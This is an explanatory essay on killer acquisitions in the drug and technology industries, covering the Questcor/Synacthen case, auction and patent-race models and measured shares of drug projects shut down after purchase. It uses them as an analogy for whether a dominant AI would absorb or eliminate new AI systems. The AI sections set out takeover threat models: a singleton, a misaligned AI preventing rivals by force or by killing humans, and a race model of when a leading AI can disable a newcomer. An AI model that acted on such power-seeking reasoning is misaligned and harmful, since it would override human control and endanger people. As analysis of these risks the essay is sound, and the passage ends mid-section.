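# Killer acquisitions and the absorption of startups as a model for how a leading AI would treat new AI systems

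## What a dominant firm or a dominant AI can do about a newcomer

A killer acquisition is the purchase of a firm, or of the rights to its product, in order to end a project that would have competed with the buyer. It is the extreme case of a cooptive acquisition, in which the buyer removes a threat by using a young competitor's people and technology in its own existing business. Economists and lawyers have studied such purchases among drug makers and technology companies. Their findings may bear on whether an AI system far more powerful than any other would absorb new AI systems or prevent anyone from building them. No experiment settles that question, and the evidence about firms is an analogy that applies better in some respects than in others.

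### Questcor and Synacthen

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) begins with a case from the drug industry. Most of the detail comes from the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017), which five states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, filed in court.

In 2001, Questcor Pharmaceuticals bought the drug Acthar for $100,000 plus modest royalties. Acthar contains ACTH, a hormone from the pituitary glands of pigs, and doctors use it to treat infantile spasms, a rare and very serious seizure disorder in children under two. It was the only ACTH drug approved for treating patients in the United States. A vial cost $40 when Questcor bought the drug. In August 2007, the company raised the price overnight from $1,650 to $23,269, and it later reached $34,034. Treating one infant could cost well over $100,000. Acthar's yearly sales passed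 $1 billion in 2015.

Doctors abroad treated the same conditions with Synacthen Depot, a synthetic ACTH drug sold by the Swiss firm Novartis. According to the FTC, Questcor had seen Synacthen as a threat since 2006. It tried to buy the drug in 2009 and failed. It then kept watch, but did not try again while it believed that nobody else planned to bring Synacthen to the United States.

Novartis had meanwhile decided to sell the US rights. Dozens of companies expressed interest, and three reached the stage of formal offers and near-final contracts. All three planned to seek US approval and to price Synacthen well below Acthar. In October 2012 Questcor learned that at least one other firm was bidding and immediately contacted Novartis. Only months earlier, top Questcor officials had questioned whether Synacthen would have any positive value for the company. The FTC alleged that Questcor's plans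 for the drug were only "inchoate" and that it made its initial offer after limited investigation of the drug. But Questcor guaranteed substantially more money than the other bidders, and in June 2013 it signed a deal, agreeing to pay at least $135 million. If the FTC had its facts right, Questcor was paying mainly to keep other companies from getting the drug.

These allegations never went to trial. Mallinckrodt, which had bought Questcor in 2014 for about $5.9 billion, settled the case. The FTC announced that the company would pay $100 million and license Synacthen to another developer for infantile spasms and nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder. BioWorld calculated that the payment equalled about 35 days of Acthar sales. Mallinckrodt said it continued to "strongly disagree" with the allegations, as American Pharmaceutical Review reported in *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*.

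Cunningham and colleagues write that Questcor did not develop Synacthen. This needs a small qualification, because a later owner, Mallinckrodt, did eventually do some work on the drug. In July 2018 it began a mid-stage trial of MNK-1411 in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in boys. PMLive's *Mallinckrodt doses first patient in muscular dystrophy trial* identifies MNK-1411 as a long-acting form of the same kind of synthetic hormone. The trial began five years after the purchase and more than a year after the settlement, in a disease that the three rival bidders had not been aiming at. Mallinckrodt stopped it in December 2019 with 44 of a planned 132 patients enrolled, citing slow recruitment among other reasons, according to the Muscular Dystrophy Association's notice *Mallinckrodt Pharmaceuticals Releases Statement to DMD Community Announcing Discontinuation of Clinical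 Trials* (2019).

### Five responses

Questcor's conduct changed over those years while its interest stayed the same, and this is a reason to set out the whole range of what an incumbent (the firm that already dominates a market) can do about an entrant (a firm that has come into the market or may do so). Five responses are open to it:

- It can tolerate the entrant, as Questcor left Synacthen alone between its failed approach in 2009 and the news of another bidder in 2012.
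- It can trade. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit counterweight to Google, raised $13 billion from Microsoft, a deal that Lemley and Wansley, in *How Big Tech Is Killing Innovation*, treat as a case of a large firm drawing in a possible rival.
- It can block the entrant, for instance by rationing access to something the entrant needs in order to grow.
- It can buy and shut down, which is what the FTC accused Questcor of doing in 2013.
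- It can buy and integrate, as Google did with DeepMind, one of the first prominent AI startups.

A dominant firm can combine these responses. The American law professors Lemley and Wansley argue in *Coopting Disruption* (2024) that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft do so by investing in startups that might disrupt them, rationing access to resources, and seeking regulation that makes it harder for startups to compete. If a startup becomes a threat anyway, they say, these companies buy it and redirect its people and assets to their own needs. Lemley and Wansley say this explains why nobody in twenty years has commercialised a new technology in a way that threatens the five.

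The responses differ in two ways that matter for the comparison with AI. First, a purchase needs a willing seller, while blocking needs nobody's consent. Novartis, for example, wanted to sell the US rights and took the best offer. Second, integration keeps whatever made the entrant dangerous in use under new ownership, while a shutdown leaves the market much as blocking would have, except that the seller has been paid. Outsiders often cannot tell at the time of a purchase whether the buyerIntends to integrate or shut down what it bought, which is partly why estimates of killer acquisitions are scarce. For drug companies, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions.

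The law also affects which response an incumbent chooses. Merger review lets antitrust agencies examine a purchase, and challenge it, before it harms competition. In the United States, only deals above a size threshold require notification and a waiting period. Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* gives that threshold as $133.9 million from 17 February 2026, and most purchases of startups fall below it.

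FTC staff counted 616 deals worth $1 million or more that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them, according to Fox Business' *FTC signals crackdown on loopholes protecting Big Tech's unreported acquisitions*. About 65% of them cost between $1 million and $25 million, and 94 exceeded the size threshold for reporting but were still exempt. Because the staff looked only at unreported deals, the count shows that small purchases are plentiful but not what share of all startup purchases they make up. An agency can also sue after a deal is done, as the FTC did with Questcor's owner three and a half years after the Synacthen deal.

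### The same choice for an AI

In many arguments about AI takeover, a future in which AI systems seize control from humans, a misaligned AI with a large lead over every other system would use that lead to prevent anyone from building another that could match it. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Some writers put humans in the same position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, describes how the first actor to build a superintelligent system could use it to stop all other AI programmes by threat or military force.

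The end state of this story is what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The definition is deliberately wide, so a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could qualify. Bostrom, a philosopher, thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind. One route he described was for an agency with a decisive technological lead to stop others from catching up.

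The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, gives the usual explanation in *The Problem* for why a superintelligence would worry about a new AI. Humans on their own may be no match for a superintelligence, but they could build a second one with different goals. If the first had an easy way to get rid of all rivals for good, it would probably take it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI adds that an AI could try to watch humanity closely enough to catch every attempt to build a competing system, while clever people did their best to evade it. Soares thinks the AI would find killing everyone much easier.

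Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed that comparison in the comments, arguing that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. Another commenter argued that assigning several superintelligent guards to every living person would take few resources compared with keeping those people alive. If they are right, a leading AI would have the resources to leave humans alone and still prevent any rival from emerging. The dispute is about how many resources prevention would take. Both sides accept that an unchecked rival might be dangerous, which gives a leading AI a motive to act but doesn't determine what it would do.

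Timing matters as well. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the contest as a race between two AIs that seek power. Let A be the time the leading AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, D the time the newcomer needs to prepare a defence, and L the newcomer's lag, that is, how much later it began. The leading AI can disable the newcomer if

A < L + D.

Suppose, reading the time units in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model as days, that an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the newcomer is 15 days behind. The newcomer is safe on day 18, 12 days before the attack is ready. If the newcomer is instead 60 days behind and the attack takes 6, the attack comes before the newcomer has started. With some random variation around figures like these, the probability that only one AI survives is about 0.3% in the first case and close to 100% in the second. Kirk-Giannini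 and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. In the model, a newcomer is a threat only if it gets far enough to defend itself, so a leading AI that means to attack has reason to do it early.

In this model an AI can attack, defend or pursue its other goals, but it cannot make an offer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out on purpose. They doubt that a deal would hold, since the leading AI would still gain by attacking once the newcomer had made its concessions. They concede that the leading AI might keep an agreement if there were much to gain from trade.

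A leading AI might also absorb a newcomer or its abilities, whether by combining their goals, copying what the newcomer can do or keeping it on as a subordinate. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raised the possibility that several AI systems would negotiate a shared utility function, a single way of scoring outcomes that all of them would then follow. The definition of a singleton also allows for absorption. Bostrom says that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as long as it can deal with any that become a threat.

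*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that an AI with many objectives would weigh more considerations and would not necessarily want power over the world. This objection seems weak, because an AI with more objectives has more that a rival could interfere with. But the argument about rivals does assume that the AI wants to stay dominant, much as the theory of the firm assumes that a company wants profit.

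If we reason from Questcor to AI, Questcor corresponds to the leading AI, meaning the AI with the most power at a given time, and the newcomer is a new system that could come to rival it. The match is reasonably clear for half of the table below, and the other cells are marked "unclear".

| Part of the market case | In the Questcor case | Counterpart among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Questcor, with the only US ACTH drug | The leading AI |
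| Entrant | Whichever of the three other bidders would have won Synacthen | The newcomer |
| Profit | Earnings from Acthar | How far an AI achieves its goals |
| Purchase price | At least $135 million, to Novartis | Unclear: what the leading AI would pay with, and whether the newcomer or its developers would receive it |
| Court | Courts that could hold Questcor and Novartis to their contract | Unclear: who could hold the leading AI to a deal |
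| Regulator | The FTC | Unclear: perhaps human governments, while they can still constrain the leading AI |

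## Why a dominant firm will pay more for a rival than anyone else

Questcor outbid three companies that planned to sell Synacthen, although by the FTC's account it had hardly worked out what it would do with the drug. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained in 1982 that a dominant firm may outbid others even when it has little use for what it is buying, because it can lose more from a rival's success than the rival stands to gain.

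### The efficiency effect

Gilbert and Newbery modeled a monopolist and a potential entrant competing for the patent on a new technology, which the entrant needs to enter the market. As Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, the firm that spends the most on research in this model is certain to win the patent, so the race works like an auction.

Let M be the monopolist's profit if it keeps the market to itself, I its profit if it has to compete with the entrant, and E the entrant's profit in that case. The entrant earns E if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it will bid up to E. The monopolist earns M if it wins and I if it loses, so it will bid up to M − I. It outbids the entrant whenever M − I is greater than E, which is the same as

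M > I + E.

A monopolist will outbid an entrant for a startup if one firm can make more from the market than two competing firms make together. *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, 2024) uses a textbook market in which the price equals 1 minus the total quantity sold and production costs nothing. A monopolist sells 1/2 at a price of 1/2 and earns 1/4. Two identical firms, each taking the other's output as fixed, sell 1/3 apiece at a price of 1/3 and earn 1/9 each. The monopolist will therefore bid up to 1/4 − 1/9, or 5/36, while the entrant will bid only up to 1/9, or 4/36. This extra incentive to buy is called the efficiency effect, where "efficiency" refers to the firms' higher combined profit, which customers fund through higher prices.

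The inequality is less obvious when the new product differs from the old one, because a second product may bring in customers who did not want the first. Two competing firms might then earn more together than the monopolist earned with its old product alone. But a monopolist that wins the patent can sell both products. Letina and colleagues point out that it could charge the same prices as two competitors would, so it must earn at least as much as the two would together. If selling both would not raise its profit, it can leave the patent unused and still keep the entrant out.

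The advantage disappears if the innovation is drastic, meaning so much better than the old technology that its owner can charge a full monopoly price without losing customers to the old technology. An entrant with a drastic innovation takes the whole market and expects to earn as much as the incumbent would with the same technology, so it will bid as much. In the model of Letina and colleagues, the incumbent buys an entrant with an ordinary innovation but never one with a drastic innovation, because the acquisition would create no extra profit for the two firms to share. Acquisitions are more common in the model when the firms have to settle the deal before they know whether the innovation is drastic.

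The result also depends on there being only one way into the market. In his Oxford thesis, Vickers (1985), *Patent Races and Market Structure*, considers several patents, any one of which would let the entrant in. The monopolist now has to win all of them, and it has to pay E for each. With N patents, keeping the entrant out pays only if

M − I > N × E.

In the textbook market above, this fails once there are two patents, because 5/36 is less than 8/36. A monopolist that would easily win a single auction may therefore give up when there are several.

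Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the firms could not trade the patent after the race. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) showed that if they can, the firm that is better at research wins, whether or not it is the incumbent. One firm then acquires the other's patent, and the market is still a monopoly. Salant saw no more reason to expect the incumbent to buy out the entrant than the reverse. Gilbert and Newbery replied that firms able to trade patents could also trade the means of doing research, so the incumbent could buy those first. Vickers thought Gilbert and Newbery's original argument held in most cases, partly because antitrust authorities were unlikely to let a monopolist take an exclusive licence to a competing patent.

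In *Bargaining in Patent Licensing with Inefficient Outcomes* (Tauman, Weiss and Zhao, 2017), an outside inventor owns a technology that is useless to a monopolist but would let other firms enter its market. The inventor can exploit the monopolist's fear of entry by selling a few licences to entrants before approaching it. These early sales shrink the profit that the inventor and the monopolist have to divide, but they make the threat of further sales worse. In one version, an inventor who has sold no licences would sell two if the talks failed, while an inventor who has already sold one would sell three more, leaving the monopolist with four competitors instead of two. So even a monopolist that would pay more than any entrant may face some entry before it gets the patent.

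Tauman and colleagues mention a rough parallel in the coffee business. Keurig, which held the patent for producing single-serve coffee pods, sold four licences in 2001. Green Mountain Coffee Roasters completed its purchase of Keurig in 2006 and bought the four licensees in 2009 and 2010.

### The replacement effect

A firm that pays the most for a product may still have little incentive to develop it. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares how much a monopolist and an outside inventor would gain from the same cheaper production method. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 with the old method and would earn 150 with the new one. It gains only 50 by inventing, because the new profit replaces the 100 it already earned. An outside inventor has no existing profit to lose, so if the improvement is large enough, it can gain the full 150 by licensing the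 method to a competitive industry.

This is the replacement effect. For smaller improvements, the old method limits what the inventor can charge, but Arrow proved that the inventor still gains more than the monopolist would. The gap is widest in absolute terms for large inventions, where it equals all of the monopolist's old profit.

Arrow seems to disagree with Gilbert and Newbery about whether monopolists have strong or weak reasons to innovate, but they make different assumptions about what happens if the monopolist does nothing. Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent in the monopolist's market, so an idle monopolist keeps its profit of 100. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, an idle monopolist loses the patent to an entrant and its profit falls to I. The same firm can therefore want to own a new product because it fears competition, yet be reluctant to release it because of its existing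 sales.

Gilbert warns that Arrow's proof is about cheaper ways of making existing products and does not carry over directly to new ones. A monopolist that sells both the old and the new product can sometimes aim each at a different group of customers, and gain more from the new one than an entrant could. The replacement effect is more reliable when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to measure these opposing forces among makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Incumbents had strong motives to pre-empt entrants and a substantial cost advantage over them, but still innovated later. Igami estimated that the replacement effect, the loss of incumbents' own existing sales, could explain at least 51% of the delay. In that industry, at least, the motive to pre-empt entrants did not fully offset the replacement effect.

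### When research is uncertain

Jennifer Reinganum, another economist, objected in 1983 that the firm that spends the most on research isn't certain to make the discovery first. In her model, spending only raises a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment. She showed that if the innovation is drastic, the incumbent does less research than the entrant and is less likely to make the discovery first.

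Vickers gives a short proof. Let V be the value of making the discovery and W the value to a firm of its position while the race is still on. Each firm does more research until the cost of a little more effort equals what the discovery would add:

marginal cost of research = V − W.

The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until some firm makes the discovery, so being in the race is worth more to it and making the discovery adds less. Suppose the discovery is worth 100 to whichever firm makes it, and being in the race is worth 40 to the incumbent and 30 to the entrant. Making the discovery then adds 60 for the incumbent and 70 for the entrant. If the cost of research rises with the square of effort, the incumbent does six-sevenths as much research as the entrant and wins about 46% of the time. If the incumbent faces several equally placed entrants, its chance of winning is below 1/n, where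 n is the total number of firms.

Reinganum's result extends to some but not all innovations that fall just short of drastic. If the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent's fear of entry can again be the stronger motive. Gilbert says it is easy to construct plausible examples in which the incumbent spends more than twice as much on research as the entrant.

The two models differ in timing as well as uncertainty. Gilbert and Newbery in effect let the incumbent move first, while Reinganum had both firms choose at once. Vickers notes that when the firms move simultaneously, the entrant can be more likely to win even without any uncertainty about research. He concludes that the assumptions about timing and uncertainty both matter.

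Buying a project that already exists avoids part of this problem. An incumbent that signs a contract is certain to get the project, even if nobody knows whether it will succeed. The efficiency effect therefore applies again to the decision to buy, while the replacement effect applies to what the buyer does next.

### Purchase, development and competition

Cunningham and colleagues put the two effects into one model, which they used to guide their study of drug projects. It has three stages:

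1. An entrepreneur has an unfinished project, and an incumbent can buy it.
2. Whoever owns the project decides whether to develop it, at a cost k, or to abandon it and sell what is left for a liquidation value S.
3. The project succeeds or fails, and the firms compete for customers.

The firms work backwards from the last stage. M is now the incumbent's profit if the new product never appears, whether or not the incumbent has other competitors. I and E are again what the incumbent and the entrant earn if they compete, and B is what the incumbent earns if it owns both products. The project succeeds with probability p(E) if the entrant develops it and p(I) if the incumbent does.

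At the second stage, success would add E to the entrant's profit, since it has no other product. It would add only B − M to the incumbent's, because some customers for the new product would have bought the old one. Each firm develops the project if the cost is no higher than its own threshold:

entrant's threshold = p(E) × E − S

incumbent's threshold = p(I) × (B − M) − S.

If developing the project costs more than the incumbent's threshold but less than the entrant's, the entrant would develop it and the incumbent would shut it down.

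At the first stage, the incumbent has to pay the entrant at least what the project is worth to the entrant, which is p(E) × E − k if the entrant would go ahead with it. An outside buyer with no competing product would value the project the same way, so competition from such buyers does not change this minimum price.

Suppose first that the incumbent would shut the project down. Cunningham and colleagues call this purchase "acquire to kill", and it pays if

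p(E) × (M − I) ≥ p(E) × E − k − S.

The left side is the loss that the incumbent expects to avoid. The right side is how much more the project is worth to the entrant than to a buyer who will only liquidate it. Rearranging the terms shows the connection with Gilbert and Newbery:

p(E) × (M − I − E) + k + S ≥ 0.

If M is greater than I + E, the purchase is always profitable. It can be profitable even if M is a little less than I + E, because the buyer also saves the cost of development.

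If the cost is low enough for the incumbent to develop the project itself, the purchase is "acquire to continue". It pays if

p(E) × (M − I) ≥ p(E) × E − p(I) × (B − M).

Here the incumbent still gains from the lack of competition, because it sets the prices of both products so that they do not undercut each other. Cunningham and colleagues find that this second condition can fail if firms compete by choosing how much to produce, in which case the entrant keeps its project.

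### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the incumbent earns 100 if the new product never reaches the market, 40 if an entrant sells it in competition, and 115 if the incumbent owns both products. A successful entrant earns 45. The project has a 0.5 chance of success whether the incumbent or the entrant owns it, and is worth nothing if abandoned.

Success would add 45 to the entrant's profit, so the entrant develops the project if the cost is at most 0.5 × 45 = 22.5. Success would add only 15 to the incumbent's profit, so the incumbent develops it if the cost is at most 0.5 × 15 = 7.5.

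If development costs 10, the entrant would go ahead on its own and expect to make 22.5 − 10 = 12.5, so it will not sell for less. Without buying, the incumbent has a 0.5 chance of losing 60, an expected loss of 30, so it is better off paying 12.5. Once the incumbent owns the project, developing it would cost 10 and bring in 7.5 on average, so it shuts the project down.

If development costs 5, the entrant expects to make 17.5 and sets its price to match. The incumbent buys again, but this time it develops the project, because the 7.5 it expects to gain from success is more than the cost. The table shows the incumbent's expected profit from each choice, after the purchase price and any development cost. It also covers a development cost of 25, at which neither firm would develop the project.

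| | Cost 5 | Cost 10 | Cost 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum price of the project | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Do not buy | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Buy and shut down | 82.5 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Buy and develop | 85 | 85 | 82.5 |

At a cost of 10, any price between 12.5 and 30 leaves both firms better off than no deal. Cunningham and colleagues assume the entrant gets only the minimum price. Letina and colleagues assume it also gets a share of the gain, which affects how attractive it is to start such projects.

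This room for bargaining may also help explain how Questcor could guarantee so much more than the other bidders. They would have paid for the profit they expected from selling Synacthen, while Questcor had its profits from Acthar to protect.

The model assumes that both sides know the project's chance of success, which is a strong assumption for an unfinished product. If the incumbent puts it at 0.5 but the entrant puts it at 0.9, the entrant values its project at 0.9 × 45 − 10 = 30.5. That is more than the incumbent will pay, so there is no sale.

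### What removes the motive to kill

If both developing and launching the product are free, the incumbent in the example still buys the project but has no reason to stop it, because even a small expected gain is worth having. Letina and colleagues look at innovations that are finished but still cost something to bring to market. With the figures above, an entrant would launch a finished product at any cost up to 45, while the incumbent would launch it only at a cost of up to 15, so the incumbent would shelve a working product if the launch cost fell between those figures.

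An incumbent has no special reason to buy a project that does not overlap with its business. Its old product earns 100 whoever owns the new one, and the new one adds 45 for either owner, so both firms have a threshold of 22.5. But more overlap does not always give the incumbent more reason to buy. If the two products are very close substitutes, competition would leave the entrant with so little profit that it would not develop the project, so the incumbent does not need to buy it.

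If a startup's market doesn't overlap with the buyer's, that rules out only a purchase meant to stop the startup from competing. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models two competing firms that may each buy a startup in an unrelated market for its staff, partly to keep them from the other firm. The purchase can lower the combined profits of the buyer and the startup. A startup can therefore disappear after a wasteful purchase even if it never threatened the buyer.

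Synergies work in the other direction, by making the incumbent better at developing the project than the entrant. The killing range disappears if the incumbent's advantage in the chance of success is at least as large as the entrant's advantage in the gain from success:

p(I) / p(E) ≥ E / (B − M).

In the example, the right side is 45/15, so the incumbent would have to be three times as likely to succeed as the entrant. That is impossible, because the entrant's chance is 0.5. Even an incumbent certain to succeed would have a threshold of only 15, and would shut down projects costing between 15 and 22.5. If the entrant's chance were 0.3, an incumbent with a chance of 0.9 would have the same threshold as the entrant, 13.5. Large synergies can therefore remove the motive to shut a project down, but a buyer can be much better than the seller at developing a product and still prefer to stop it.

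The motive also weakens when the buyer has more existing competitors. A new product takes customers from every firm in the market, so a buyer with many competitors takes most of them from other firms, while a monopolist takes them all from itself. In the example, the new product earns 45 but raises the incumbent's total profit by only 15, because the incumbent loses 30 of its existing profit. If four equal firms shared that loss, the buyer would lose only 7.5 and gain 37.5 overall from success, which would raise its threshold from 7.5 to 18.75. It would then shut down only projects costing between 18.75 and 22.5. This calculation holds the entrant's profit at 45. More competition would normally lower that profit too, but Cunningham and colleagues prove that the gap between the thresholds narrows even then.

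When there are several incumbents, all of them benefit if one buys the entrant and shuts it down, so each would prefer that another pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless find that at least one incumbent is more likely to buy the entrant when there are more possible buyers, though the buyer is then less inclined to kill the project.

Future competition has a similar effect. When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies, and most of the drug's profit disappears. An incumbent with many years of patent protection left therefore has much more to lose from developing a substitute than one whose patent is about to expire, which will treat a new project much as the entrant would.

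## How often firms buy competitors to shut them down

The theory explains why a buyer might shut down what it has bought, but not how often this happens. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this in the drug industry, where new products go through the same stages of testing and outsiders can follow a project even after it changes hands. No database records why a buyer stopped a project, so they estimated the number of killer acquisitions by comparing how often development stopped after different kinds of purchase. Most of the criticism concerns what can be inferred about buyers' motives from those stoppages.

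### Following 16,000 drug projects

The sample has 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. Other companies later bought the firms behind 22% of them. Cunningham and colleagues counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's own drugs only if it targeted the same disease by the same mechanism. For example, two calcium channel blockers for high blood pressure overlap, but a calcium channel blocker and an ACE inhibitor do not, because they treat the condition by different mechanisms. By this strict test, nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with something the buyer already sold or was developing.

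It is harder to tell when a project has ended. The database lists only 14% of the projects as terminated, although earlier research implies that companies abandon more than 80% of drug projects. Cunningham and colleagues therefore checked each project for activity in each year, such as a new trial or a patent application, and treated inactivity as a sign that its owner had abandoned it. The chance of activity in a given year was 19.9%.

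"Killer Acquisitions" compares three groups of drug projects: those bought by a company with an overlapping drug, those bought by a company without one, and those that nobody bought. The comparison adjusts for each project's age, disease and mechanism, and measures each project against its own record before the purchase. After a purchase, the yearly chance of development activity was 17.5% if the buyer had no overlapping drug and 13.4% if it did. This gap of 4.1 percentage points means that overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue. The two groups of purchased projects did not differ significantly in the three years before the purchase.

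The gap in development seems to come from buyers stopping overlapping projects outright rather than working on them more slowly. Overlapping projects were 14.9 percentage points more likely to show no activity at all after the purchase. When Cunningham and colleagues left out the projects that never showed activity again, the gap in development disappeared.

In the model, a buyer with few competitors has more reason to stop a project, and the results mostly fit this. In markets with few similar drugs on sale, overlapping projects were 36.3% less likely to continue than other acquired projects. In more crowded markets there was no detectable drop, but the difference between the two kinds of market is only weakly significant.

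The evidence on patents is weaker. As the model predicts, development fell less if the buyer's own drug was within five years of losing its patent, but this result is strong in one version of the analysis and absent in another. Cunningham and colleagues say it depends on how they adjust for a project's age and comes from a relatively small sample.

Overlap also helped to predict who bought a project. A company was almost four times as likely to buy a project if it had an overlapping drug, when buyers were compared with randomly chosen acquirers. Large companies own more drugs and so overlap with more projects. When Cunningham and colleagues compared buyers with firms of similar size, the effect shrank by about two-thirds but remained significant. If companies sought out overlapping projects because they knew the field and could develop them well, those projects should continue more often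 after the purchase.

### From stopped projects to a share of purchases

To turn the gap into a number of killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues assume that there are two kinds of overlapping purchase. In a killer acquisition, the project has no chance of continuing. In any other overlapping purchase, it has the same chance as a project bought by a company with no overlap, 17.5% a year. If n is the share of killer acquisitions among overlapping purchases, then

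13.4% = n × 0 + (1 − n) × 17.5%.

This gives n = 23.4%. Since 22.7% of acquired projects overlap with the buyer's drugs, killer acquisitions make up 23.4% × 22.7% = 5.3% of the total. The higher figure, 7.4%, comes from assuming that, without the motive to kill, overlapping projects would have continued as often as projects that nobody bought. Cunningham and colleagues also give a more cautious count that includes only the extra projects that showed no activity after the purchase.

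| Basis of the estimate | Share of overlapping purchases | Share of all purchases | Number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with other acquired projects | 23.4% | 5.3% | 46 |
| Compared with projects nobody bought | 32.7% | 7.4% | 63 |
| Only projects with no later activity | 14.9% | 3.4% | 29 |

The yearly numbers count drug projects, so one takeover of a company with five projects counts five times.

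The range from 5.3% to 7.4% reflects two assumptions and leaves out statistical error, which is larger. The gap of 4.1 percentage points has a standard error of 1.9, so the data are compatible with a gap of about 0.4 to 7.8 points, which means killer acquisitions could make up 0.5% to 10% of purchases. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, because a buyer may wait a while before shutting a project down, and because a buyer's expertise should make overlapping projects more likely to continue, which would hide some of the killing. But the calculation also attributes the whole gap to killing, so the true share is lower if buyers stopped some of these projects for other reasons.

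On any of these figures, most purchases are not made to kill a competing drug. But the total includes many buyers that had no competing drug and so no reason to kill anything. Buyers with a competing drug and few other competitors are a closer comparison to a dominant AI. For them, the same arithmetic suggests that roughly 36% to 41% of purchases of overlapping projects may be killer acquisitions.

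The effect on the supply of medicines is much smaller than these percentages might suggest. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 13 more projects a year would continue, an increase of 4.3%, if overlapping projects did as well as those nobody bought. *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined*, by the law professor Jonathan Barnett, cites an estimate by the legal scholar Amy Madl that zero or one of these a year would have reached the market. Buyers will therefore often have paid to stop a project that would have failed anyway.

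### Other reasons to stop a project

The gap was 12.1 percentage points when the acquired company had only one project, compared with 5.0 among all acquired projects. If the gap arose because companies that bought several projects at once kept the best and dropped the rest, it should have been smaller for single-project companies.

The buyer might also want the technology behind a project more than the project itself. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues compared the acquired drug's chemical structure with those of drugs the buyer started before and after the purchase. Identical molecules score 1 on their similarity scale, and the average score was 0.133. Buying an overlapping drug changed the score by only 0.001. Buyers did not cite the acquired patents more often either.

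Some companies buy startups for their staff, but that motive is unlikely to explain the result. Only 22% of the inventors at the acquired firms went on to work for the buyer, and their average output fell by about 30%, from 4.57 patents in the five years before the purchase to 3.16 in the five years after it. Output fell by less than 10% among inventors who went elsewhere. However, Cunningham and colleagues could not link the inventors to particular projects, so they do not know whether the people behind the terminated drugs were among those who joined the buyer.

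Activity on the projects did not decline before the purchase, and among deals with a known price, overlapping targets did not sell for significantly less than others. Both findings suggest that the buyers were not picking up failing projects cheaply for what could be salvaged.

### What a terminated project says about motive

Barnett, whose article had support from the Berkeley Research Group Institute, thinks regulators have read far too much into the study. He describes its main effect as 3.7%, which makes it sound smaller than it is because the figure, taken from a simpler version of the analysis, is in percentage points. From a base of about 18%, a drop of 3.7 points means that roughly one in five projects that would have shown activity in a given year did not. Barnett's objections about motive are more serious.

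One explanation, from Madl, is that a company may buy a second project as a hedge in case its own fails in trials, then drop whichever does worse. This would lead the buyer to stop many overlapping projects without having planned to when it bought them. Hedging probably happens, but it doesn't easily explain projects that showed no activity at all after the purchase, since an untested backup is of little use. It also doesn't explain why the effect would be concentrated in markets with few competing drugs.

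Barnett also points out that two drugs can treat the same disease by the same mechanism but suit different patients or have different side effects, so some purchases counted as overlapping posed no threat to the buyer. But the strict definition also misses some competitors, because drugs that treat the same disease by different mechanisms can compete. When Cunningham and colleagues excluded projects that matched the buyer's drugs only by disease, the remaining nonoverlapping purchases no longer had a significant effect on development. They think their "nonoverlapping" group may therefore include some killer acquisitions.

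Barnett correctly points out that the test of chemical similarity can miss cases where a buyer stops a project but uses its clinical data or manufacturing know-how to improve its own drug. The improved drug need not resemble the abandoned one, and the buyer may have no reason to cite the old patents.

Sale prices are some evidence against the idea that firms buy competitors to shut them down. Barnett argues that a buyer protecting a monopoly should be willing to pay more than other buyers, but overlapping projects did not sell at a premium. Cunningham and colleagues did not expect a premium because they assume that sellers get only the minimum price, but one should appear if sellers can bargain for more. The price estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest premium.

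Even if the overall estimate is right, it doesn't show which deals were killer acquisitions. The study shows that more overlapping projects stopped than expected, but any one of them may have stopped for other reasons. In the Questcor case, the FTC had more evidence, including what the company's own officials had said about Synacthen before the bid.

### Licences and research agreements

Questcor's purchase of Synacthen would not have counted as an acquisition in the study that made the deal famous. Cunningham and colleagues count a project as acquired only if another company buys the firm that started it, whereas Questcor bought the rights to a single drug. In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) looked for drug deals of every kind between 2014 and 2018, including licences and joint research, and examined what happened to the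 projects involved.

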